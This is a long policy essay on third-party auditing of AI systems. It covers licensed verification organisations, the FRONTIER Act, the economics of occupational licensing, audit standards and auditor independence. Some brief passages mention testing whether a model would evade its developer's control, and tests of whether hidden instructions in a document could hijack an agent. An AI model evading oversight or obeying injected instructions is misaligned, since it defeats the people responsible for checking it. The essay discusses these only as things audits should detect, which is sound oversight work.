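The idea of an IVO comes from a more radical proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) argued that governments cannot write detailed rules for AI fast enough. It proposed that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes. Hadfield and Clark developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023).

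Under this design, private regulators could compete by being lenient, because companies would prefer a regulator that asked less of them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes and punishing private regulators that fall short. That is feasible for outcomes like minor self-driving car accidents, which happen often enough to measure. It is much harder for catastrophes, because a careless regulator and a careful one might both go ten years without one.

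Fathom, which promotes private verification bodies, took up Hadfield and Clark's idea and sponsored SB 813. The law California eventually passed keeps the private verifiers but leaves out the parts of the scheme that were meant to keep them honest. The government does not set outcomes, and companies do not have to buy the verifiers' services.

### Federal licences

Two proposals in Congress come closer to the original. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) highlighted its most disputed feature, a three-year override of state laws. The draft would also have created a federal centre to license IVOs. According to the Californian committee's summary, the centre would set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest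 rules and standards of practice, receive their findings, and suspend or revoke their licences. Every large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to check whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its safety measures were adequate.

In July the sponsors put much of this into a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) counts five original cosponsors. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) splits the IVO's two jobs between different auditors:

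| | Compliance audit | Assessment of adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| What the auditor decides | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework | Whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough |
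| Who may do it | Any third party with "demonstrated competence" and no financial interest in the developer | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

The largest developers would need both. The division makes sense because judging whether a framework is adequate takes more expertise than checking whether a company followed it. It also addresses the main weakness of the Illinois law, under which a developer can write a lax framework, follow it and get a favourable report. But the smaller developers in the first column could still do this, and nobody would check their auditor's competence in advance.

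An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff, and how it would keep up with the technology. Before granting a licence, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe. Expert panels could advise on particular risks.

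That test is demanding for the applicant and perhaps impossible for the official. Under the bill, protection is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would speed up drug research but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 20,000 people, which amounts to 20 expected deaths. A skilled auditor might estimate the probability, though with wide error, but no examination in computer science would qualify her to decide whether the drugs are worth the risk. If Congress licensed her to answer that question, it would be giving a political decision to a private firm.

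The FRONTIER Act's rules on losing a licence go further than those of most licensing boards, which punish misconduct or incompetence. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had not carried it out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to record every weakness it finds. It would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. These rules matter more because the bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

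Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim and colleagues point out, so much would depend on the criteria its IVOs apply. It would not override stronger state laws, so one auditor might need both a federal licence and a Californian registration number. Neither is imminent. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

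### What licensing does to quality, price and supply

*Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Hayne Leland, 1979) sets out the main economic argument for licensing professionals such as dentists and accountants. If customers cannot tell good practitioners from bad ones, they will pay everyone the price of average work. The best practitioners, whose work costs more to do, then leave the market, which lowers average quality and pushes the price down further. A minimum standard can stop this decline. Leland found that a standard was most likely to help where customers care a great deal about quality and where good work costs little more than bad. He also warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard would probably set it too high, because its members gain from having fewer competitors.

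Carl Shapiro's *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986) starts from a different problem, which is that customers cannot see how much effort a practitioner makes. Licensing requires practitioners to train, which makes good work easier, so they are more likely to do it. But customers pay for the training. Licensing therefore helps customers who value quality highly and hurts those who would have been content with cheaper work. Milton Friedman had used a similar point to argue for certification, which lets customers choose between a certified practitioner and a cheaper, uncertified one.

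Both models assume that the customer wants good work, but a developer that buys an audit may not. A careful auditor and a careless one will usually reach the same conclusion about a developer that complies with the criteria. A developer that doesn't comply is better off hiring the careless auditor, who is more likely to miss the problem.

Suppose that 60 of 100 auditors are careful and pass 5% of the non-compliant developers they examine, while the other 40 are careless and pass 40%. If 200 non-compliant developers choose their auditors at random, they receive 38 false passes. If they all choose careless auditors, they receive 80, as many as if there were no careful auditors. Reducing the number of careless auditors from 40 to four would leave the total at 80 if those four could handle all 200 audits. If the 60 careful auditors held a voluntary certificate, non-compliant developers could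 still choose uncertified auditors, and false passes would fall only if regulators, insurers or customers refused those auditors' reports.

So the case for excluding the worst auditors is stronger in AI than in most occupations, provided that a licence does exclude them. The evidence from other fields is not encouraging. A 2015 White House review of the research found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies, and with higher prices in nine of 11. One of the more careful studies, by Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000), compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from states with stricter licensing of dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dental care in those states cost more.

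Licensing can also considerably reduce the number of practitioners. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing an occupation raised wages by about 15% and reduced employment by about 29%. Customers seemed to value the licensed service more, which offset about four-fifths of the increase in price. After also counting the losses to workers, they found that licensing did more harm than good on average.

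There are exceptions. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that when American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by around 7%. Many midwives were untrained at the time, and ways to prevent deadly infections were well understood, so even a basic test could do a lot of good. AI auditing today also has many untrained practitioners, but it has few well-understood ways to prevent harm.

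The closest evidence comes from accountancy. John Barrios (2022) studied the American rule that raised the education required of new certified public accountants to 150 credit hours, roughly a fifth year of university. Because states adopted the rule at different times, he could compare accountants who had qualified under it with those who had not. The rule reduced the number of both good and weak candidates entering the profession, and he found no sign that those who did enter were better accountants. He studied a longer training requirement, not licensing itself, so his results do not show that accountancy would be as good without licences. But they suggest that requiring AI auditors to have a degree in machine learning, which legislators might do because a degree is easier to check than the ability to find a fault, could reduce the number of auditors without improving their quality.

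### How many auditors are there?

A strict licence would be easier to justify if there were plenty of auditors to choose from. Nobody knows how many people are qualified to audit AI, partly because nobody has settled what would qualify them. A 2024 British government report, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,500 employees, but only 84 of the firms specialised in it. The total includes large consultancies for which AI is a sideline and companies that sell software tools. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are only a few hundred full-time frontier safety evaluators. Both figures could be accurate, since someone who can check Larch's selection ratios may not know how to test whether a model would evade its developer's control.

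A rough calculation shows where the shortage of auditors would matter most. Suppose an assessment of a frontier developer takes ten specialists three months, twice a year. That is five person-years of work per developer, or 50 for ten developers. If 300 specialists exist, the assessments would take up a sixth of their time. The workload could become unmanageable after excluding specialists who work for governments, hold shares in a developer or would like a job at one. Suppose a state also requires a yearly audit of 5,000 hiring tools, each taking one person a month. That would need more than 400 full-time auditors, though ordinary statisticians could do most of the work.

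The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July allows for a shortage of IVOs in two ways. The largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first licensed one had room for a client. An IVO could also subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist organisation while remaining responsible for the whole, so a ten-person group that knows a lot about biological weapons could contribute without building the legal and accounting staff of a full IVO. Under the first provision, though, the duty would never begin if no applicant met the standard, and if only one did, every large developer might have to queue for the same firm. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and what was keeping others out.

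### Matching the control to the work

These figures suggest different controls for different audits. Licensing is worth its cost for the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, because one lenient auditor could serve all of them, a false pass could be disastrous, and the higher fees would fall on companies with billions in revenue. Applicants for a licence should have to show that they can find faults. A regulator could give each applicant a system with known defects and count how many it reports, which would test the rate of false passes directly.

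For hiring and similar tools, a licence of that kind would probably shut out small firms and raise prices for companies such as Larch, and there is little evidence that it would improve audits. A legislature could instead reserve compulsory audits for accredited firms and let new firms practise provisionally while an accreditor repeats a sample of their audits. Larch's statistician could then start work in her first month. If the accreditor recomputed her ratios from the raw logs and found that she had missed the applicants who withdrew, she would have to correct the report before taking on another client.

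A register like California's would still be useful alongside either arrangement, because the accreditor or licensing authority has to know who is practising. But the first compulsory audits in Illinois can begin on 1 January 2028, a year before California's register has to open. Unless Congress acts sooner, developers will choose those first auditors themselves.

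## What must an AI auditor know, and by what standards should the work be done?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which rewrote the whole bill in May, requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", whichever auditors the developers choose. It is unclear what that phrase refers to for AI. American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" as the name of the AICPA's rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules help an auditor confirm a bank balance, but they don't help an auditor find out whether a developer followed its plan for keeping a model from helping to make a pathogen.

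Perhaps the legislators meant the words more loosely, as whatever standards AI auditors generally accept. But the amendment does not define the words, and AI auditors do not yet agree on a set of standards. A developer's lawyer could probably defend almost any serious-looking method under either reading.

### Three kinds of standard

"Standards" for AI audits can mean three things. Competence standards set out what the auditor must know. Conduct standards govern how she plans the work, how much evidence she gathers and how she words her conclusion. Standards for what is being audited set the criteria that the auditee must meet.

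An audit report is hard to interpret if there is no standard for the auditor's competence, for how the work is done, or for what the system must achieve. Suppose Larch publishes a favourable report on its hiring tool. Without a standard of competence, readers can't tell whether the tool had no faults or the auditor was unable to recognise them. Without a standard of conduct, "we audited the tool" could mean that an expert spent two months recomputing selection ratios or one afternoon talking to the head of data science. Without fixed criteria for the tool to meet, even a skilled and careful auditor could conclude only that it is "fair" or "responsible", which readers could take to mean almost anything.

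Independence does not fill these gaps. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, propose a scale for grading an auditor's independence, but concede that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

### What accountants' standards cover

Accountants have the best-developed standards of conduct. Outside America, many of them use ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial statements. As EY summarises it, the practitioner must follow ethical rules, understand the subject and the level of assurance, obtain the necessary evidence and express a conclusion. These requirements are not specific to finance, and accountants already apply the standard to sustainability reports and internal controls. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust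 in AI* (2025) announces a joint paper with the AICPA that argues for accountants as AI assessors. Both bodies represent accountants and so have an interest in that conclusion, but they have a good case on standards of conduct.

These standards require enough evidence but are too general to specify how much is enough for a language model. An invoice shows the same figure every time an auditor checks it, but a model may refuse a dangerous request on Monday and answer it on Tuesday, or answer once the user rewords it. The attestation standards leave the practitioner to decide how many times to ask, in how many wordings, and with which tools connected to the model.

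They also have little to say about an auditor who uses AI herself. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that professional codes regulate who controls the auditor, but not whether her software runs on the same model as the auditee's. This matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If the auditee's checks and the auditor's each miss a share *p* of faults, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then

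share of faults that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two checks each miss 20% of faults independently, 4% of faults escape both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% escape both. An auditor could therefore follow every rule of her profession and still triple the number of undetected faults by choosing software that tends to miss the same faults as the other check.

The AICPA proposed changes to its attestation standards in February 2026, partly to cover sustainability reporting and other emerging areas (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*). It had not approved them by August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. Germany's institute of public auditors had already issued a voluntary standard for auditing AI systems, IDW PS 861, in 2023. It sets out how auditors should plan, conduct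 and report on the work, and provides criteria on ethics, law, traceability, security and performance. The auditor examines the company's own description of its system, including management's comments on how well the system meets the criteria.

### What the ISO/IEC standards cover

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known international standard for which an AI company can seek outside certification. It requires an organisation to establish, maintain and keep improving an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews by which it runs its AI work.

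The standard does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum selection ratio, so Larch could earn a certificate for managing its tool well even if the tool failed the four-fifths requirement.

ISO/IEC 42006 covers the certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and accreditors can use it to judge whether a certifier is fit to work on ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It addresses the competence of the certifier's staff, its use of outside technical experts, its impartiality, and when it should suspend or withdraw a certificate. It also has a mandatory annex on audit time, which ought to make it harder for a firm to allow too little time for an audit.

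BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) justifies specific competence criteria on the grounds that the certification market is new. But accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 began while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that received its own in May 2025.

An accredited certifier who follows ISO/IEC 42006 examines a management system. She may ask to see the results of Larch's tests, but she can issue the certificate without running any herself.

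| Document | The auditor's competence | The conduct of the audit | What the auditee must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation standards, such as ISAE 3000 | In general terms | Yes | Nothing; the criteria come from elsewhere |
| IDW PS 861 | Assumes a German public auditor | Yes | Criteria on ethics, law, traceability, security and performance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | Requirements for managing AI |
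| ISO/IEC 42006, with ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Yes, for certifiers | Yes, for certification | Nothing; ISO/IEC 42001 supplies the requirements |
| Illinois's law | "Demonstrated competence" | "Generally accepted auditing standards" | Mostly the developer's own safety framework |

### Joining controls to tests

In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and writes a standard for them, announced a joint certification. They describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

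The certification has two parts. One is a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant uses the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria to report on a company's controls, such as those over security and confidentiality. The other is certification against AIUC-1, AIUC's standard, which involves technical tests of the agent and new tests every quarter. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reports that one of its AI products went through more than 900 such tests for its AIUC-1 certificate. Some checked whether the product invented facts, and others whether hidden instructions in a document could hijack it.

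This combination comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to covering what worries most people about an AI agent, because someone runs the agent. But the number of tests means little unless a buyer also knows how many the product failed, how bad the failures were and who set the pass mark. AIUC updates its standard quarterly, so certificates from January and October may attest to different requirements. Frequent updates are probably right for a technology that changes this fast, but they make certified products hard to compare.

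The certification is also still a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Meanwhile, the AICPA is revising the Trust Services Criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI. The first customers may therefore get reports based on criteria that the AICPA is about to replace.

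Other evaluators copy the format of these reports. One practitioner told the Journal of Accountancy that most people presenting results to customers "take a page out of the SOC playbook" and produce something like a SOC 3, the short public summary. The familiar format makes a report easier to read, but it does not show that the work met the accountants' standard.

### Five kinds of knowledge

Larch's tool could go wrong in several ways, and spotting each one takes a different kind of knowledge.

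- **Testing and statistics.** A gap between men and women in one month's figures may be luck. Conversely, a model that gives a harmful answer 3% of the time will still give 100 safe answers in a row about once in 20 attempts.
- **Security.** An engineer may have been able to edit the logs from which the auditor computes her ratios.
- **Governance and controls.** Larch may have a fairness officer whom the sales director can overrule.
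- **Law.** A statute may count someone who abandoned the application form halfway as an applicant, while Larch's figures leave her out.
- **The field of use.** Recruiters may routinely reopen the rejected pile when a manager phones with a favourite candidate, so the scores do not settle who gets an interview.

Few people have all five of these skills. If one candidate in five were good enough at each skill, and the skills were unrelated, only one in 3,125 would have them all. That would be four of the 12,500 people who worked for British suppliers of AI assurance in 2024. The skills overlap in practice, so the true number is surely higher, but a licence that required every individual to have all five would leave almost nobody to do the work.

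An audit team can combine different kinds of expertise. Mahajan and co-authors, who audit AI that reads medical scans, have a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours together reviewing every case in which the software failed. The data scientist can count the missed tumours, and the radiologist can judge which of them a tired doctor would also have missed.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly argues that neither a technical nor an assurance background qualifies someone to assess everything at a frontier developer. Technical evaluators understand attacks and model behaviour, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence. Desai runs a firm that sells this work, which may explain the enthusiasm for accredited assessors, but the argument holds even if that enthusiasm is discounted.

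All this is a reason to license firms as well as individuals. The firm decides who joins the team, how many days they get and whether a colleague reviews the file before anyone signs. It can also keep a security specialist on staff for the one audit in four that needs one. But if only firms were licensed, a careless lead auditor could move to a competitor after a bad audit. Lead auditors should therefore need their own licences, and to earn one they should have to show that they can question a specialist's work, even if they could not do that work themselves.

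Illinois applies its competence requirement to the firm. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The clause does not expressly require those people to work on the current audit, so, read literally, it would let a firm qualify by having hired them for an earlier job. The lead auditor who signs the report needs no particular qualification, but the report must list everyone who took part, so readers can look up whether any of them had tested a model.

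### Credentials for individuals

ISACA, a professional association for auditors of information systems, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). Candidates must already hold an active qualification as a certified information systems auditor (CISA), certified internal auditor (CIA) or certified public accountant (CPA), according to Data Centre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*.

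Much of the AAIA's value as evidence of competence therefore comes from the qualification the auditor earned before it. ISACA's CISA, for example, normally requires a 150-question exam and five years of relevant work, part of which a degree can replace. Holders must then complete 120 hours of continuing education every three years. The AAIA adds three subjects: AI governance and risk, AI operations, and tools and techniques for auditing AI. An AAIA holder should know how to run an audit and what to ask about an AI system. The credential is weaker evidence that she can design an experiment, and it is no evidence that she knows about hiring law or pathogens.

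Its entry rule also excludes many of the people who know most about model behaviour. A researcher experienced in getting models to misbehave cannot sit for the AAIA without first qualifying as an auditor or accountant. That requirement may be fair for someone who wants to lead audits, but it would be a poor rule for the specialists on the team.

EY reports that the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors brings experts together to "lay the foundation for algorithmic auditing standards". Belonging to a group that helps write standards is different from passing a test on them, so anyone hiring a member should still ask what she had to do to join, whether anyone examined her and how she keeps her knowledge current. Continuing education matters more here than in accounting, where someone who qualified in 2016 can still rely on most of what she learned. An AI tester who qualified in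 2024 may never have examined an agent that works unattended for a day.

### One audit, from scope to signature

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, set out a procedure for an outside assessor and tried it on two real systems, a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm and a tool that helped a public agency decide who should receive housing assistance. They prefer the word "assurance" because they associate audits with punishment after the fact, but their procedure is an audit in the ordinary sense because it judges evidence against criteria and reaches a conclusion.

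The attestation standards require the auditor and the organisation to agree on the scope first. For the housing system, they would decide whether to examine only the model's recommendations or the whole process until a family gets a home. The auditor would also find out which laws and standards apply.

She then finds a named person for each of six roles: leader, designer, developer, deployer, end-user and member of an affected community. This was hard in the trials because several people had more than one role. Three successive teams had also worked on the housing system, so some of those who made the early decisions had left.

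The interviews come next, and in the trials each took one to two hours. The questions cover the system's whole life, from why it was built to how staff monitor it. A leader at the private firm said the tagging project came from the business's eagerness "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain". The project's designer described "building something that no one was asking for". An end-user at the housing agency had wanted concrete information on the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it.

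The auditor should also collect the data, source code, models and documents, and use them to check what people told her. She then gives each aspect of the system one grade for process and one for outcome, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For organisational feasibility, for example, the process grade depends on whether the team studied how staff already did the job, and the outcome grade on whether the system fits their work. All aspects count equally, which is convenient but odd, because weak testing of a housing model could hurt a family far more than a weak business case could.

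These grades lead to one of four conclusions about the whole system:

1. The auditor did not have enough access to judge.
2. She had access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but she lacks evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

After the assessments are reviewed, the report is issued with recommendations based on the next level up on the scale. In Illinois, the lead auditor would also have to sign it.

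The trials tested only part of this. Kim and colleagues interviewed four people about the tagging tool, which was already out of use, and seven about the housing system, but collected no data, performance results or documents from either. Under their own scale, a strict auditor would presumably have had to stop at the first conclusion in both cases. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. Members of the team that designed the method also applied it, and they had developed the grading scale partly from the tagging case.

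They also showed the method to six experts from their professional contacts. Most thought it comprehensive and easy to learn, but one called it too high-level and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose systems. A corporate lawyer could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. That is a fair argument for making it compulsory. A research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance, helped to fund the study.

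The interviews uncovered failings that no technical test would reveal. They showed that nobody wanted the tagging tool, which even nine hundred tests of its accuracy would have missed. But the trials can't be used to estimate how often the method would pass a bad system, because nobody knew independently which faults the systems had.

### What published audits do

Aviation has a stricter standard, under which aircraft makers must show that parts which work separately also work together. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when they don't. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed audits that look for this kind of problem in AI. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that considered how an AI system's parts interact with one another, with other systems or with the people around them.

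They compared these with three conditions from aerospace: an independent outside auditor, a recognised standard or certification scheme, and tests of the whole system for risks that arise at that level. They selected documents in a way that largely guaranteed the last condition would be met, but one study that claimed to audit skin cancer classification systems measured only the models' performance.

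The other two conditions, an independent auditor and an established standard, were rare. Only 26 of the 58 documents used the word "auditor", and most of those didn't give the auditor's position or qualifications. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, so at most about 15 could have had an independent outside auditor. Fewer than 5%, or at most two documents, referred to an established standard. Together, the 58 documents used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 qualities.

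These figures describe the research literature better than they describe paid audits. About two-thirds of the documents proposed or outlined an audit instead of applying an existing method, and there is less reason to name an auditor in a proposal. Davis and colleagues also searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. But a court deciding what "generally accepted" means for AI would have to consult much the same literature, and it would find dozens of methods with little sign that any is generally accepted.

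Illinois could fix part of this before 2028. It could name the AICPA's attestation standards as the rules of conduct and require an examination rather than agreed-upon procedures. It could also require people with each of the relevant skills to work on the audit itself. Limits on what a model may do are much harder to write, and until someone writes them, the auditor will have to judge most developers against their own promises.

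## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

Even a skilled auditor with good standards may have a reason to be lenient if the company she audits is also her customer. In the auditee-pays model, the company chooses its auditor and pays her fee. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that most outside audits of algorithms work this way today. The international definition of a third party allows it.

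### How a client gains influence

Larch can influence the result before the audit begins, through its choice of auditor. Suppose it interviews three firms and asks each how it would treat applicants who withdrew after a long wait. Two would count them as rejected, which would push the women's selection rate below the limit. The third would leave them out, and Larch hires that firm. This doesn't require anyone to lie, and the auditor may sincerely think her method is right.

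Once hired, the auditor would like to keep Larch as a client. Suppose she makes a profit of $20,000 a year from the account and has a 90% chance each year of keeping it while her reports are favourable. She can expect nine more years of work, worth $180,000. If an unfavourable report cuts her chance of keeping the account next year to 50%, her expected future profit falls to $100,000. An honest unfavourable report would therefore cost her $80,000. If only one false pass in 50 came to light, each exposure would have to cost her $4 million to offset that incentive.

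An auditor has more money at stake when it also sells advice to the company it audits. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it, so a dispute over the accounts put both at risk. An auditor who gives advice may also have to judge her own work later. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's safety controls and then reports favourably on them. The prospect of a job can also weaken an auditor's independence, since someone who hopes to join the developer next year will not want to embarrass her future colleagues.

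The developer can also shape what the auditor examines and what the public reads. Brundage and colleagues report that when frontier developers give outsiders access to private information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Control over publication is especially valuable. Under the weaker audit in the earlier example, a non-compliant developer had a 40% chance of passing. If it could commission three such audits in private and publish only the best, its chance of having a pass to show would be 78%, assuming the auditors' errors were unrelated.

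Auditors can favor the company that pays them without being corrupt. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors assessed five ambiguous accounting cases. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for a business dealing with the company. Those in the first group were on average 30% more likely to conclude that the accounts followed the rules, although no real client or fee was involved.

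The usual defence of letting companies pay their own auditors is that auditors have reputations to protect. Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that a firm with many clients has little to gain from doing one of them a favour and a lot to lose if the others find out. This argument is good for a large accounting firm but weaker for a specialist in frontier AI. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, a listed client that provides more than 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven of them, paying equal fees, to stay below 15%, so if there were ten such developers, only one firm could do it.

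### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different rules would help comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). Gujarat already required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside audit every year. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who measured pollution and reported the readings to the state regulator.

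Working with that regulator for two years, the economists took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected 233 of them for a new system. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
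3. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, which is fine dust and soot. According to the independent measurements, 59% did. So the auditors passed 93% of plants when only 41% complied, which means that at least 56% of the passes were false and at least 88% of the violators passed. The weaker audit in the earlier example passed only 40% of non-compliant developers. A suspicious number of the reported readings also fell just below the legal limit.

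Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the false reports under the old system are unlikely to have come from a lack of skill or equipment.

The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut theirs. An honest report was riskiest for those plants, because the regulator reserved its heavy penalties for extreme violations.

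It is hard to tell which change caused the improvement. Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so no group had random assignment without the re-checks, or central payment at the old market price. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, so the years can be compared, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the re-checks were real. A legislature that copied only the central pool might not get the same results, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of a re-check could save money by never visiting the plant.

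The old market did have some good auditors. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion paper by the same economists, found that plants with better auditors received fewer costly penalties and that better auditors seemed to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise. Auditors can therefore profit from honesty even when the audited company pays them, if the regulator knows whose reports to believe, but the reward in this market was evidently too small to make most reports true.

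How far the result applies to AI depends on the kind of audit. Another engineer can repeat a chimney reading in an afternoon, and another statistician can recompute Larch's selection ratios from the same logs. It is much harder to repeat a judgement that a frontier developer's safety staff have real authority, so re-checks would do less to keep that kind of auditor honest.

### Car exhausts and clothing factories

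If non-compliant developers look for lenient auditors, having more auditors to choose from could make audits more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, 2013) found this pattern in 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The state capped the price of a test, so garages could not charge much more for a better one, and drivers mainly wanted to pass.

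The study was observational, and cars in crowded markets may differ in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. But customers whose cars failed went elsewhere, which fits lenient testing better than cleaner cars. This finding also complicates proposals to fix AI auditing by adding firms, which would relieve the shortage of specialists but also give a developer more places to go after a bad report.

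In the clothing and electronics trades, large brands send auditors to their suppliers to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) compared nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid and when at least one of the auditors had been to the factory before.

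Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run and have fewer violations, which could explain some of the difference. The study also found that all-male teams and teams with less training or experience reported fewer violations. Changing who pays would not have fixed those problems. Still, the Gujarat, New York and factory studies cover very different industries and all point the same way, and the only randomised one found a very large effect.

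### The rules in Illinois and California

Illinois and California both try to limit conflicts of interest while still having the audited company pay the auditor. The table compares the wording of the Illinois General Assembly's May amendment with that of California's AB 1405, using the enacted text from CalMatters.

| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other | The auditor may have no financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence |
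| Fee for the audit | Allowed | Allowed if "reasonable" |
| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | No express ban |
| Auditing one's own work | No express rule | Banned if the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated what she would examine |
| Job talks during the audit | No express rule | Banned for the people doing the audit |
| Moving from the auditee to the audit team | No express rule | Banned for 12 months for staff with a material role in the subject of the audit |
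| Moving from the audit team to the auditee | No express rule | Allowed once the audit is over |
| Conflicts of interest in the report | The report must disclose them | Not among the required contents |
| Limit on years with one client | None | None |

The Illinois law does not define "financial interest". Suppose an audit firm also earns $10 million a year advising the developer. If the phrase means only shares and loans, the firm can still take the audit. If it includes any expected income, it would seem to cover the audit fee too, which the law expressly permits. That gives a court a good reason to prefer the narrow reading, which would allow the advisory work. The audit report might not disclose that work, because the disclosure clause covers the conflicts of the personnel involved and does not clearly extend to those of the firm.

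California's rules cover more. Even without an express ban, a bonus for a favourable report would probably breach the general clause on financial ties. The rule on auditing one's own work would apply to the firm in Desai's example, which helped to design the controls. But the firm could sell the developer other advice, such as help with a merger, unless a reasonable observer would think the fees were large enough to impair its independence.

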